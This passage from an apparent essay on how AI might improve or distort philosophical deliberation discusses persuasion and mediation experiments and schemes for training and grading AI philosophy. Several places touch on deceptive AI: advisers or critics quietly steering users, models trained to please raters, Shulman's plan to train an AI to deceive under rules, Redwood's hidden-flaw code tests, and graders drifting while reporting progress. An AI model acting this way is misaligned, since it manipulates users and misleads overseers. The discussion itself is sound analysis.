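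Shemmer discusses a related case. A man's informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and now wants the actual man to convert. Shemmer suggests that the informed self should give advice only if someone the man reasonably trusts could, in principle, see the justification for it. He thinks a theory of well-being with this constraint clashes with ordinary intuitions. The constraint may still be a sensible rule for AI advisers, which could tell the legislator that simplicity favours the plan without telling her that the plan is what she truly values.

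The influence matters more when many people share an adviser. If the parliament would otherwise have split evenly between the two views, the adviser's consistent preference for simplicity could produce a large majority for the plan. No member would have a worse endpoint by the subjectivist's standard, but a habit of the adviser's that nobody chose would have changed the vote.

Some interference is bad by nearly every standard. Lying to the legislator about whether the minds suffer takes her further from the truth, from both of her idealised selves, and from any procedure she is likely to prefer. Carlsmith says that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call either pursuit a mistake without knowing which self to follow. He also discusses a more general test, credited partly to Carl Shulman, which treats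 persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, like a pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything. This test catches crude cases, but it also flags people's attachment to whichever town they happen to be raised in, which few would call brainwashing. It might also miss a novel that turned altruists into egoists without telling any falsehoods, since the novel might work only because of its content.

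The example also supports a distinction that a commenter drew in reply to Dai, between being ignorant of the answer to a question and being undecided between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two states can feel the same, but they call for different help. More research by AI can remove ignorance. If the legislator is undecided, an AI can show her what each way of reasoning implies, but it would mislead her if it claimed to have found the answer. The commenter thinks Dai overestimates how hard it is to understand how philosophy works, perhaps because he mistakes indecision for ignorance. A realist will reply that the legislator is ignorant, since either totalism is true or it isn't. The commenter also expects to be satisfied with the philosophy of an AI trained on alignment researchers' judgments, because most prominent alignment researchers share his anti-realism. A realist could take this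 as a warning that the AI would adopt its trainers' standard without anyone having settled the dispute.

One argument for deferring to reflection is that it is prudent whether or not all good procedures converge. If they do, someone who clings to her present views loses out, and if they don't, no outcome is better than another. A reader of Carlsmith's work objects that this argument suits only people whose values are still vague. Someone with firm convictions can lose something she thinks worth fighting for and get only the fairly arbitrary result of one procedure.

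### Gut reactions and large changes of view

The reader who told Dai that gut feeling protects people from murderous theories was challenging the idea that reflection improves people's views. Dai's example of the computer game with sentient creatures also raises harder questions than whether to switch it off, such as whether the player may close one of two identical copies running on the same computer. Leaving everything running isn't a safe choice, because if switching off is permissible, the player is wasting resources that could do more good elsewhere. AI will raise many such questions.

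Dai later suggested using instinct and reflection as checks on each other, but this works only if they go wrong in different cases. AI could make their errors less independent. People who have lived with charming companion systems for years will have strong feelings about digital minds, and the makers of those systems will have helped to form those feelings.

Evolutionary debunking arguments give a reason to distrust older gut reactions too. Dale and Saad explain them with a thought experiment in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that you were given a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Similarly, the argument goes, natural selection shaped some or all of our values and doesn't track moral truth, so those values are unjustified. Philosophers have used local versions of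 the argument against retribution, self-interest and favouritism towards our own species, and global versions against morality as a whole. Dale and Saad describe all these arguments as extremely controversial.

If a local argument succeeds, a large change of view may be an improvement. Dale and Saad imagine that people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to their ancestors. An AI that exposed this bias would move people far from their present opinions, and a realist should probably welcome the change. But the argument only removes support for the old view, and whatever replaces it needs support of its own. The AI's own moral views are open to the same kind of challenge if developers trained it to give answers that customers liked.

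Dale and Saad doubt that subjectivism fully protects beliefs about value from being debunked by explanations of where they came from. Subjectivists may reply that people's attitudes settle what is valuable, much as they settle what is polite, and nobody debunks the rules of etiquette by explaining their origins. But suppose a woman believes that wasting food is always wrong, and her idealised self would drop the belief on learning how it evolved. The evolutionary facts then count against the belief by her own standard, and an AI that told her about them would be helping her.

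The global arguments are harder to use. If every moral judgment is suspect, so is the judgment that an AI should follow the true moral theory, and we have no trusted judgments left for choosing a replacement. Dale and Saad note that when an argument threatens so many beliefs at once, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than the beliefs. Even a sound local argument can be applied too broadly. An AI that learned to dismiss favouritism towards humans as tribal might also dismiss the importance of friends and family for the same reason. People therefore have most reason to welcome a large change when the argument for it challenges a particular attitude and they can still judge the result by their other convictions.

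## How AI could improve philosophical deliberation

Someone who wants to test a view about digital minds against her other convictions has to find the strongest objections to it, check her own reasoning, read what others have written and understand the people who disagree with her. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that AI could help with all of these tasks. They ask readers to imagine how badly philosophy would be set back if every book, article and notebook vanished overnight, and they think AI could matter to the field about as much as writing has.

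### The argument for using the tools

Clay and Ontiveros claim that philosophers with good AI tools would be significantly better at their main tasks, such as finding alternatives to their positions, detecting errors and justifying claims with arguments. They also claim that people who do these things better are more likely to reach true views, or at least to get closer to them. On one common definition, philosophy progresses when philosophers come to know more philosophical truths or get closer to knowing them. It follows that philosophy would probably progress more with the tools.

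They also argue that philosophers have a prima facie obligation (one that other duties can outweigh) to put effort into any method of making progress in proportion to how much it helps. This obligation applies only insofar as someone ought to be doing philosophy at all. They expect AI to become useful to philosophers soon and think its usefulness depends partly on whether philosophers help to build it. They conclude that philosophers should put significant effort into developing it now and use it once it is available.

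The claim that better performance leads to truer views is the most doubtful part of the argument. A philosopher who can find ten new arguments for what he already believes may become harder to correct. Tools for finding errors and alternatives would counter this, but only if he uses them on his own views as readily as on his opponents'. Clay and Ontiveros describe what such tools could do but have not measured their effect on anyone's conclusions.

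### Objections, sources and opponents

One proposed tool would record which philosophical claims support or conflict with each other. A legislator who believes that moral status requires a stable personality could learn from it that her view seems to exclude newborn babies, while a similar view that requires only the ability to suffer doesn't. She would then have to decide whether to change her principle or her judgment about babies, as in any search for reflective equilibrium. But a tool that is good at finding objections will find some to every view, including the true ones. If she can't tell strong objections from weak ones, she may abandon a sound view or learn to ignore objections altogether.

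AI could also search the literature. Clay and Ontiveros imagine software that reads a draft as the author writes it and suggests relevant papers, and other software that keeps encyclopedia summaries up to date. Someone who reads only a summary, however, can't see what it leaves out. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Two Cultures of Philosophy* would have an AI write a whole paper on a conjecture, so that a person could see whether the idea looked promising before spending months on it. This would save people from many dead ends, but it would also lead them to drop good ideas when the AI happened to write bad papers about them.

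A philosopher could try to understand an opponent by questioning an AI simulation of them. Clay and Ontiveros suggest asking what the moral philosopher Philippa Foot would say about a problem, and they think the answers would be useful even if the system understood nothing. The user could argue back and discover which of their own replies fail. But they might defeat a simplified Foot and believe they had answered the real one. If the opponent is alive, an easy check is to ask people who hold the view whether they recognise it in the AI's description.

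### An argument with a hidden premise

AI can help to find gaps in arguments by restating them in a form that shows each step. Suppose the legislator reasons as follows:

1. This AI system learned everything it says about its feelings from human writing.
2. So the system has no feelings.

An AI critic points out that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a being could have feelings even if its reports about them were worthless. She retreats to the claim that the system's reports are no evidence of feelings. The critic replies that this relies on an unstated premise, namely that words a speaker learned from others are never evidence of what the speaker feels. Children learn the word "pain" from others, and their reports are still evidence of pain. She gives up that premise and, after some further exchanges, arrives at a better argument:

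1. Training on human writing would make this system report feelings equally often whether or not it had any.
2. A report is evidence of a feeling only if the speaker is more likely to make it with the feeling than without it.
3. So the system's reports are no evidence that it has feelings.

This argument is valid and does not dismiss what children say. It also turns part of the legislator's philosophical question into a factual one that she needs to answer: how often would training lead a system without feelings to report having them? Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that the system has feelings, and thinks that a system with feelings would report them 95% of the time. If a system without feelings would also report them 95% of the time, a report leaves her probability at 10%. If it would do so only 50% of the time, a report raises her probability to about 17%.

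The critic could instead have repaired the original argument by adding the premises that only living things can feel and that the system is not alive. The argument's author would then have kept her first conclusion and started reading about biology. A critic usually can't tell from an argument alone which premise its author left out, so if it fills the gap without asking her, it may change her view while appearing only to clarify it.

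Software can also work with arguments that people have already put into logical form. Clay and Ontiveros describe a simple program that derives conclusions from stored sentences, though it would do so just as readily if the sentences were false. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said ChatGPT Pro had helped him enormously with his "saturation view" in population ethics, on which additional copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. He said it let him formalise parts of the theory that were beyond his mathematical training. Other people can check a proof, but the claim that variety has value in itself needs support of a different kind.

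### When AI supplies the evidence

The experiments with the clearest results concern facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that responded to the particular evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop was still present two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated as true 99.2% of the AI claims they evaluated, and rated none as false.

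In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments, with 2,193 people in total, to find out why the conversations worked. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, talked to the AI and rated their belief again. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered the average rating from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. They told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. In other groups, they had the AI give much shorter answers or inform people instead of persuading them. None of these changes detectably weakened the effect. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the drop shrank to 3.8 points.

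In the second experiment, which used the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic. A single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the benefit did not depend on a conversation. The paper suggests that people might be similarly effective if they could supply comparable evidence.

These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, and participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation. Most participants also remained believers. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, about 17% ended below it after the standard conversation in the first experiment and 23% in the second.

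The findings apply most directly to philosophical disputes that depend on a factual mistake. If a voter dismisses digital minds because he thinks chatbots pick their answers from a stored list, an AI could correct him much as it corrected the conspiracy theorists. But the correction would not settle how much a digital mind's interests count.

AI can change people's answers to moral questions without giving them reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a May 2023 experiment in which participants read advice from ChatGPT before judging whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing several others. The advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument. The experimenters chose this dilemma because earlier research had found people surprisingly easy to influence on it, so the result may exaggerate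 how much people defer on moral questions in general.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), older adults also reversed their judgments after reading AI counterarguments, 37% of them about the bridge case and 32% about a version in which someone diverts the trolley with a switch. No comparison group read counterarguments from a person, so the experiment can't show whether it mattered that they came from an AI. It also can't show whether people's judgments improved, because ethicists disagree about the right answer.

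### Mediating disagreement

AI can also mediate group deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms, the system produces revised statements, and the members vote.

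To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, trained one member of each to act as mediator, and offered that person a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and their statements were somewhat shorter on average, but the system's statements still won more endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length.

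Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This gap grew by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. A further 372 people read one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. But groups converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation brought people together whether the mediator was a human or an AI.

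The researchers then ran an online assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. They found some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not shift. They found no sign that bias in the machine's statements explained the shifts. However, the machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

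A statement can also win wide endorsement by avoiding the hard question. A group divided over digital minds might unanimously agree that society should treat them responsibly without settling whether anyone may delete one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that common ground can include an agreed account of what people disagree about. In philosophy, such an account would be more useful than a vague consensus, because the group would know what to discuss next.

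Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who communicate only through a machine are not deliberating. He thinks deliberation involves trust, empathy and mutual respect, which people develop partly through friction with each other. He notes that the 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect their opponents. He also worries that people who see the AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related criticism by Volpe, who says that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of good discourse and did not recommend organising discussion to produce it.

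Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may build less trust and empathy. But they say that people may be more open when nobody else in the group can judge them, and that private mediation can include many people who would never get a place in a meeting. They think it is still an open empirical question whether a good proposal, or its lasting acceptance, requires personal contact. Sætra's objection matters most in disputes where understanding the other side is part of the aim, as it usually is in ethics.

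Other designs let participants talk to each other directly. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money among charities, with or without an AI facilitator. Participants were about equally satisfied and felt about equally well heard in both cases, but these ratings don't show whether the facilitator improved the discussions.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested the use of AI before a group discussion. They assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one of three public policies by text. Some participants first spent seven minutes with an AI that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The AI was told to stay neutral and not to press them to change their minds. Others answered similar questions in writing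 on their own, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

The researchers scored the discussions on how much participants gave reasons, respected counterarguments and tried to find agreement. The AI groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so about 62% of them did better than the median video group. They also scored higher than the groups whose members had reflected alone, which did no better than the video groups. Groups whose members disagreed at the start benefited, but groups that already agreed showed no detectable gain.

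Participants who had reflected with the AI also reported slightly more empathy for the other side than people who had reflected alone. Their views changed about as much over the whole experiment as everyone else's, but more of the change came before the group discussion. This is some evidence that the AI prompted people to think without steering them toward a particular view.

The same language model asked the questions and scored the discussions, so it may have favoured a style it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of another model and had people check a sample of 108 messages, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. The index also measures only how people argue, so it can't show whether their conclusions are true.

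### More hours of thought

Progress in philosophy depends more on hours of thought than on experiments, and AI could supply enormous amounts of thought. A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, in a comment on Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, thinks AI is suited to this because much philosophical work consists of testing a theory against one objection after another, then testing variants of the theory against those objections. There are more combinations of variants and objections than any person could work through.

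People would still have to read and understand the results. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI has made mediation faster but has not reduced the time participants spend reading and writing. If AI systems wrote 10,000 papers on digital minds in a year, a philosopher who could read 200 of them would see 2% of the work. Her conclusions would then depend heavily on how a person or system chose those 200, and on whether AI's own philosophical judgments are trustworthy.

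Dan Kaufman, the philosopher whose remarks Leiter Reports published in August 2026, objects to the aim itself. Some of his colleagues defend using AI by saying that research exists to accumulate important truths, so how people find them matters no more than how they find a cure for cancer. Kaufman answers that philosophers have disagreed credibly about every significant question for millennia and will never accumulate such a body of truths. He compares philosophy to literature, where it matters whose outlook a work expresses. He adds that subjects such as beauty and obligation presuppose feelings that software lacks, and that talking with other philosophers is an essential part of the work.

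One commenter replied that philosophy looks stuck because its solved problems leave the field. Whether matter consists of atoms was once a philosophical question, and the rejection of slavery may be a lasting achievement in ethics. Another reply was that moral agreement can reverse quickly. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophy accumulates results even if it never settles on truths. For example, philosophers know that behaviourism, which explains mental states in terms of behaviour, has trouble accounting for Hilary Putnam's imaginary "Superspartans", who feel pain but never show it.

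Another comment, which holds even if Kaufman is wrong about truth, is that philosophers may gain something valuable from working their way to an understanding, and this could outweigh the time that AI saves. Understanding also has practical uses. A parliament that adopted the right view of digital minds because an AI recommended it, without following the reasons, would not know how to apply that view to a mind that someone had copied or merged with another. The value of understanding counts against using AI to deliver finished conclusions, but much less against the critic in the earlier example, since the legislator understood her own argument better after the exchange.

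### Asking questions instead of steering

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) wants to build AI that supports people's own inquiry. He thinks modern life gives people more choices than they can handle, so they will need AI to act effectively. But if AI frames and recommends their choices, their priorities may gradually stop being their own, a result he calls "autocomplete for life".

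Koralus compares this to nudging, in which governments or employers influence choices without removing any options, for instance by enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended nudges partly by arguing that they are inevitable, since every choice is presented in some frame. Koralus replies that many choices come out roughly the same under different but equivalent wordings. He adds that a frame can arise without a designer, as an old city's layout can arise without a planner, and that such a frame differs from one an official designed to produce a result. He fears that when AI designs the frames for millions of people, it will suppress the decentralised learning through which people find their mistakes.

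His alternative is AI modelled on Socratic dialogue. It would ask questions that open up an issue, while keeping the complexity manageable and leaving the judgment to the user. In the argument about AI feelings, it would ask the legislator what connects her premise to her conclusion before offering a premise of its own. Li and colleagues' results give this approach some support, though only for seven-minute conversations about public policy. But questions can also steer the user. An AI that always asked the legislator about suffering and never about cost would influence her vote without recommending anything.

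In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill favours AI that has broadly prosocial drives and helps users reflect on their values and consider how their actions affect others, but he would not want it to promote a particular moral view. He thinks it could sometimes nudge people in ways they would approve of on reflection. Wiblin describes Anthropic as trying to give its model Claude a "thicker moral character" of roughly this kind, so that it challenges a user's framing of a problem. He says the idea unsettles many people, because they can't tell how a model is subtly changing its answers to influence them.

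Koralus has a reason to resist even MacAskill's mild version, because defenders of nudging also said they were helping people towards better outcomes without taking away their freedom. To nudge a user towards what she would approve of on reflection, the AI would also have to choose between reasonable ways of idealising her, as the adviser that favoured simple principles did.

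## Whether AI philosophy can be trained and checked

An AI that has to choose between reasonable ways of idealising its user needs good philosophical judgement. Developers train AI systems largely by scoring their outputs, so they can train this judgement only if they can score it.

In mathematics, software can do much of the scoring. An AI can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician who distrusts the AI can run the checker herself. She then needs to confirm only that the formal statement means what the AI claims.

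Philosophers have no such checker, and they disagree about methods as well as answers. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Some philosophers would take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always get $1 million. Others would take both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone. In the comments on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), one reader was baffled that anyone could admit that people who take one box end up richer and still take both. Another replied that this fact is part of the problem's description, so people who favor taking both have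 known it all along.

A developer could therefore run Newcomb's problem a thousand times without changing anyone's mind. The proof assistant Lean could verify that one-boxing follows from some principle of rational choice, but one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about the principle. To score an AI's answer, the developer has to pick a side or score only the quality of the reasoning.

### Why Dai thinks philosophy is hard to train

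Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and what makes its methods reliable. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai says he arrived at it by repeatedly asking where his last answer came from. He moved from philosophy of science to probability theory, and then to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Finally, he asked what philosophers are doing when they try to work out a decision theory. He thinks the question matters for AI because developers may need to build systems that are good at philosophy, and people have little explicit understanding of what good philosophy is.

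*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) develops the point by comparing philosophy with drawing hands. Image generators of the time often drew hands with four or six fingers. Dai lists several likely causes that also apply to philosophy: good examples were scarce, they made up a small share of the training data, and much of the rest was unhelpful. The problem with hands was fixable because developers could photograph more of them and understood the anatomy, and anyone could see at a glance that a hand had six fingers. Image generators have since become much better at hands. Dai thinks philosophy lacks these remedies because people can't quickly produce more good philosophy, have no explicit account of its principles, and can't easily tell whether a system is getting better at it.

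A commenter pointed out that a shortage of good data could mean two things. There may be plenty of good philosophy that experts could recognise, but nobody has collected it. Or people may have no clear standard of good philosophy, in which case nobody knows whether the data exists. Money would solve only the first problem. Dai gives some credence to both possibilities.

Training on human ratings might make an AI's philosophy worse. Developers often ask raters to compare two answers, then train the system to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Suppose one answer about digital minds is careful and hedged, the other is confident and contains a subtle fallacy, and raters choose the confident one 60% of the time. Ten times as many comparisons would measure this preference more precisely and reinforce the fallacy more strongly. A system could also learn good philosophical habits from the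 books in its early training data and lose them at this later stage.

These difficulties add to Dai's worry that philosophy will fall behind technology. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai guesses that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, based on the history of comparable fields such as meta-ethics and the philosophy of mathematics. The comparison is loose because philosophers in those fields had no AI to help them. But AI help is useful here only if people can trust its philosophy, and they would still be trying to establish whether they can.

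Dai says few people work on the problem, and those he has asked give quite different reasons for not worrying more. One expects the first developers of AGI to gain a large lead, quickly create computer emulations of people, and leave the philosophical questions to the emulations. This would avoid the training problem because the emulations would reason as people do, but they would also share people's philosophical weaknesses. Another said they had an unpublished idea that would almost certainly work but were too busy to write it up.

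### Is philosophy different from science?

According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. He thinks theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. In his view, philosophy progresses through small contributions by thousands of researchers, some of them mediocre, rather than through isolated visionaries. If he is right, an AI that can do the other sciences can probably do philosophy too, and many copies could work on separate parts of a problem at once. The essay still concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

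One commenter asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its methods so much less well. Mathematicians have formal logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. The commenter said these tools are far from perfect, but philosophers have nothing like them. Another commenter suggested that this is because physicists and mathematicians fix their basic terms and then work with them, whereas philosophers have to keep asking whether their terms are the right ones.

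Even if Williamson's claims are all true, they may not help developers much, because they describe how philosophers work, not how to score what they produce. A physicist and a philosopher may reason in the same way, but someone can eventually test the physicist's theory with instruments.

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thinks philosophers could get more of that kind of testing. He expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify. The advice seems sound for questions about motivation or institutions, where a bad theory leads to visible failure, but a founder whose company fails may learn nothing about the moral status of digital minds.

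The same commenter suspected that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and Dai agreed that this was possible. Another participant argued that the training problem would remain in that case. A superintelligent AI might discover a correct method if there is one, but otherwise people have to work out which methods they endorse before they delegate anything to systems smarter than themselves.

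### The argument from human knowledge

The most detailed case for optimism is *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) by the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks AI systems would likely at least come closer to those answers than people do, and uses this to support handing some large decisions over to AI.

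His main argument starts from things that people know but can't directly verify. They know that stars continue to exist after moving beyond the part of the universe we can observe, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago complete with false memories. He thinks philosophers also know some less obvious things, such as that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, is false. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not philosophical knowledge, and their philosophical ability was a by-product of the intelligence and intuitions that helped them reproduce. AI developers will aim at something much closer to philosophical competence, so they should be able to do better than evolution did.

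The argument assumes that people have a good deal of philosophical knowledge. Anyone persuaded by evolutionary debunking arguments will instead see the human case as a warning. The comparison also leaves out that evolution mostly did not select for particular conclusions about time or population ethics, whereas raters may reward them. Training directly for philosophical competence with a biased score could do more damage than not training for it at all.

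Bentham's Bulldog considers the objection that people know moral truths only because those truths are facts about their own idealised attitudes. He replies that this account can't explain knowledge about time or the existence of God. He adds that if moral truths do depend on people's attitudes, AI will find them easier to discover, because what someone would care about under given conditions is a factual matter. This second reply is too quick, because the hard part is often deciding which conditions count, as in the example of the legislator with two idealisations.

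He also considers whether an AI must be conscious to understand some questions, such as why pain is bad. He says that systems trained on human writing already agree that pointless agony is bad, and that if this isn't enough, people should build conscious AI to do the moral reflection. But to follow this advice, people would need to know which systems are conscious, which is one of the questions they wanted AI to help answer.

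### Competence as a by-product

The simplest hope is that developers won't need a special scheme for training AI to do philosophy. As a lower bound, Bentham's Bulldog imagines later versions of today's models that are better than the best living philosophers at raising objections and stating claims precisely, but still can't settle every question. He thinks most of the future's potential value would probably still be lost, because these systems would disagree about the hardest questions as philosophers do now, but they would at least make sensible and careful decisions.

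His impression from reading current models' answers is that they are worse than those of doctoral students but better than those of most undergraduates. MacAskill's account to Wiblin of how much ChatGPT Pro helped him with formal work is also one user's testimony. A proper test would have to separate skill from opinion. An examiner can check whether a system calculates the payoffs in Newcomb's problem correctly, or whether it gives the same verdict on a trolley case when she rewords it. She can't mark its choice of one box or two right or wrong, because philosophers disagree about the answer. A system could improve every year on questions with agreed answers while its views on the others just reflected its trainers' tastes.

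A more ambitious hope is that whatever makes a system superintelligent will also make it good at philosophy, because both depend on a general ability to reason. Bentham's Bulldog says he is unsure whether this is true. Careful reasoning might only make a system's views more consistent, in which case a system that began with mistaken intuitions would remain mistaken.

A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* argued more forcefully that AI will be competent at philosophy by default. The commenter said that systems can learn from the existing literature and from human evaluation, and that if their philosophy is poor, people will notice and decline to give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter added that if people can't tell good philosophy from philosophy that only looks good, they can't judge economic policy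 reliably either, and researchers should work on the general problem. Dai replied that countries can probably recover from bad economic policies. He also said he was fairly uncertain about most of the commenter's points, which leaves a lot of room for risk.

The comparison with mathematics is weak because a bad philosophical argument can remain popular for centuries, whereas mathematicians eventually reject a bad proof. Another reader offered a better reason for calm, which is that the first powerful systems don't need to be good at philosophy as long as they leave people able to do it well later. This is partly right, but it assumes that nobody makes an irreversible decision based on bad philosophical advice in the meantime.

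### A ladder of assessors

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes what he calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers first design evaluations and grade AI systems on philosophical skill, and developers use the grades to improve the systems. He expects the improved systems to be somewhat better than most philosophers, because people can recognise better work than they can produce. A reader can see that Derek Parfit's books are excellent without being able to write one. The improved systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. At every stage, the graders judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion still counts against the reasoning.

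The ladder works only if each generation passes on a sound standard. Suppose each generation independently has a 95% chance of preserving the standard, and a lost standard can't be restored. The chance that it survives ten generations is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a 90% chance, each generation would need to preserve it about 99% of the time. The 95% figure is invented, but the calculation shows that an assessment can look reliable at each step and still leave the final result in serious doubt.

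Failures would also be hard to detect. If one generation of AI systems came to value ingenuity more than truth, it would rate ingenious successors highly and report steady progress. Human philosophers could inspect later generations, but only with the skills they had at the start.

It is also unclear whether recognising good philosophy is always easier than doing it. Confirming that a chess move is the best available requires considering the possible replies about as thoroughly as finding the move does. Grading an argument may be similar, because the argument succeeds only if no decisive objection exists, and the grader has to look for one. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that grading could stop being easier than doing philosophy at high levels of skill, though he would be surprised if this happened abruptly.

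He also acknowledges that the ideal Kantian, who judges actions by the principles behind them, may be no better or worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. If so, graders who mark only skill will give both full marks, and the ladder could lead to either view. He answers that enough philosophical competence may let people see which moral theories are true, just as enough competence in biology lets them see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists had fossils and breeding experiments as well as competence, so he assumes part of what the comparison is meant to show.

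### Choosing methods that have a track record

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train many AI systems to reason in different ways. Some might rely more on intuitions, for example, or more strongly favor a simple theory over one that fits every case. Developers would then test the systems on questions with known answers and put the philosophical questions to those that do best.

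Shulman described the plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. He would start with written rules of reasoning, which might tell a system to ask whether it would accept the same argument if the political sides were reversed, or to state its hypothesis before looking at the data. Anthropic had already developed a method called constitutional AI, in which one model judges whether another model's answers follow written rules. Researchers could use this method to train systems on different sets of rules and compare the systems' accuracy. Shulman wants the winning set to be small and simple, since a huge one could amount to a list of the right answers.

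He would then train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until the AI could no longer succeed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had tried something similar with code. Its researchers told GPT-4 to write programs containing hidden flaws, tested procedures for keeping the flaws out, and made partial progress. Once a set of rules withstood such attempts at deception, people would apply it to questions nobody can check.

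His best evidence that rules can make a large difference comes from scientific publishing. He estimates that only about half of the findings in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Some journals now accept studies before anyone knows the results, which removes the incentive to present the data selectively. He says these studies hold up about as well as their statistics predict.

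Shulman would also test how well the rules extend to unfamiliar territory. An AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 could try to forecast quantum mechanics. This resembles philosophy more than predicting next month's prices does, because the evidence available at the time did not settle the question. But he points out that there is only one history to learn from. Correcting a system's forecast of quantum mechanics also gives it clues about nuclear weapons, so developers can't then use nuclear weapons as a fresh test. They could collect millions of independent forecasts about the lives of individual people, but only a few about major changes in human thought.

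Even a perfect record on factual questions might not identify the right way to do ethics. The legislator's vote on the billion digital minds depended on whether she gave more weight to simple principles or to her judgements about cases. If the rules favouring simplicity won Shulman's contest because they did best in physics, his plan would apply them to ethics too, and they would support creating the billion minds. But simplicity may succeed in physics because nature follows simple laws, and nobody knows whether morality does. If rules favouring simplicity and rules favouring judgements about cases did equally well on the factual questions, the contest wouldn't help her choose. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that different methods may suit the two kinds of question, and that a system may also need the right intuitions to start from. He hopes that superintelligent systems would at least lack common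 human biases, such as ignoring the scale of a problem because we can't picture it.

The plan is more convincing for moral disputes in which people rely on false factual claims or apply a standard to only one side. Shulman gives the example of people who wanted to bar women from a profession because, they said, women did not want to enter it. If that had been true, the bar would have been pointless. He expects honest and capable AI to expose many errors of this kind, and thinks this would damage every present ideology to some degree. He doesn't expect the answers to be perfectly accurate. Where the evidence supports 70% confidence, one party may act as though the answer were certainly yes and the other as though it were certainly no. An adviser that both sides trusted to say 70% would already be a great improvement.

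### When several models agree

Bentham's Bulldog would train several different systems, use several of these schemes at once, and trust the conclusions they converge on. How much to trust those conclusions depends on whether the systems make their mistakes independently.

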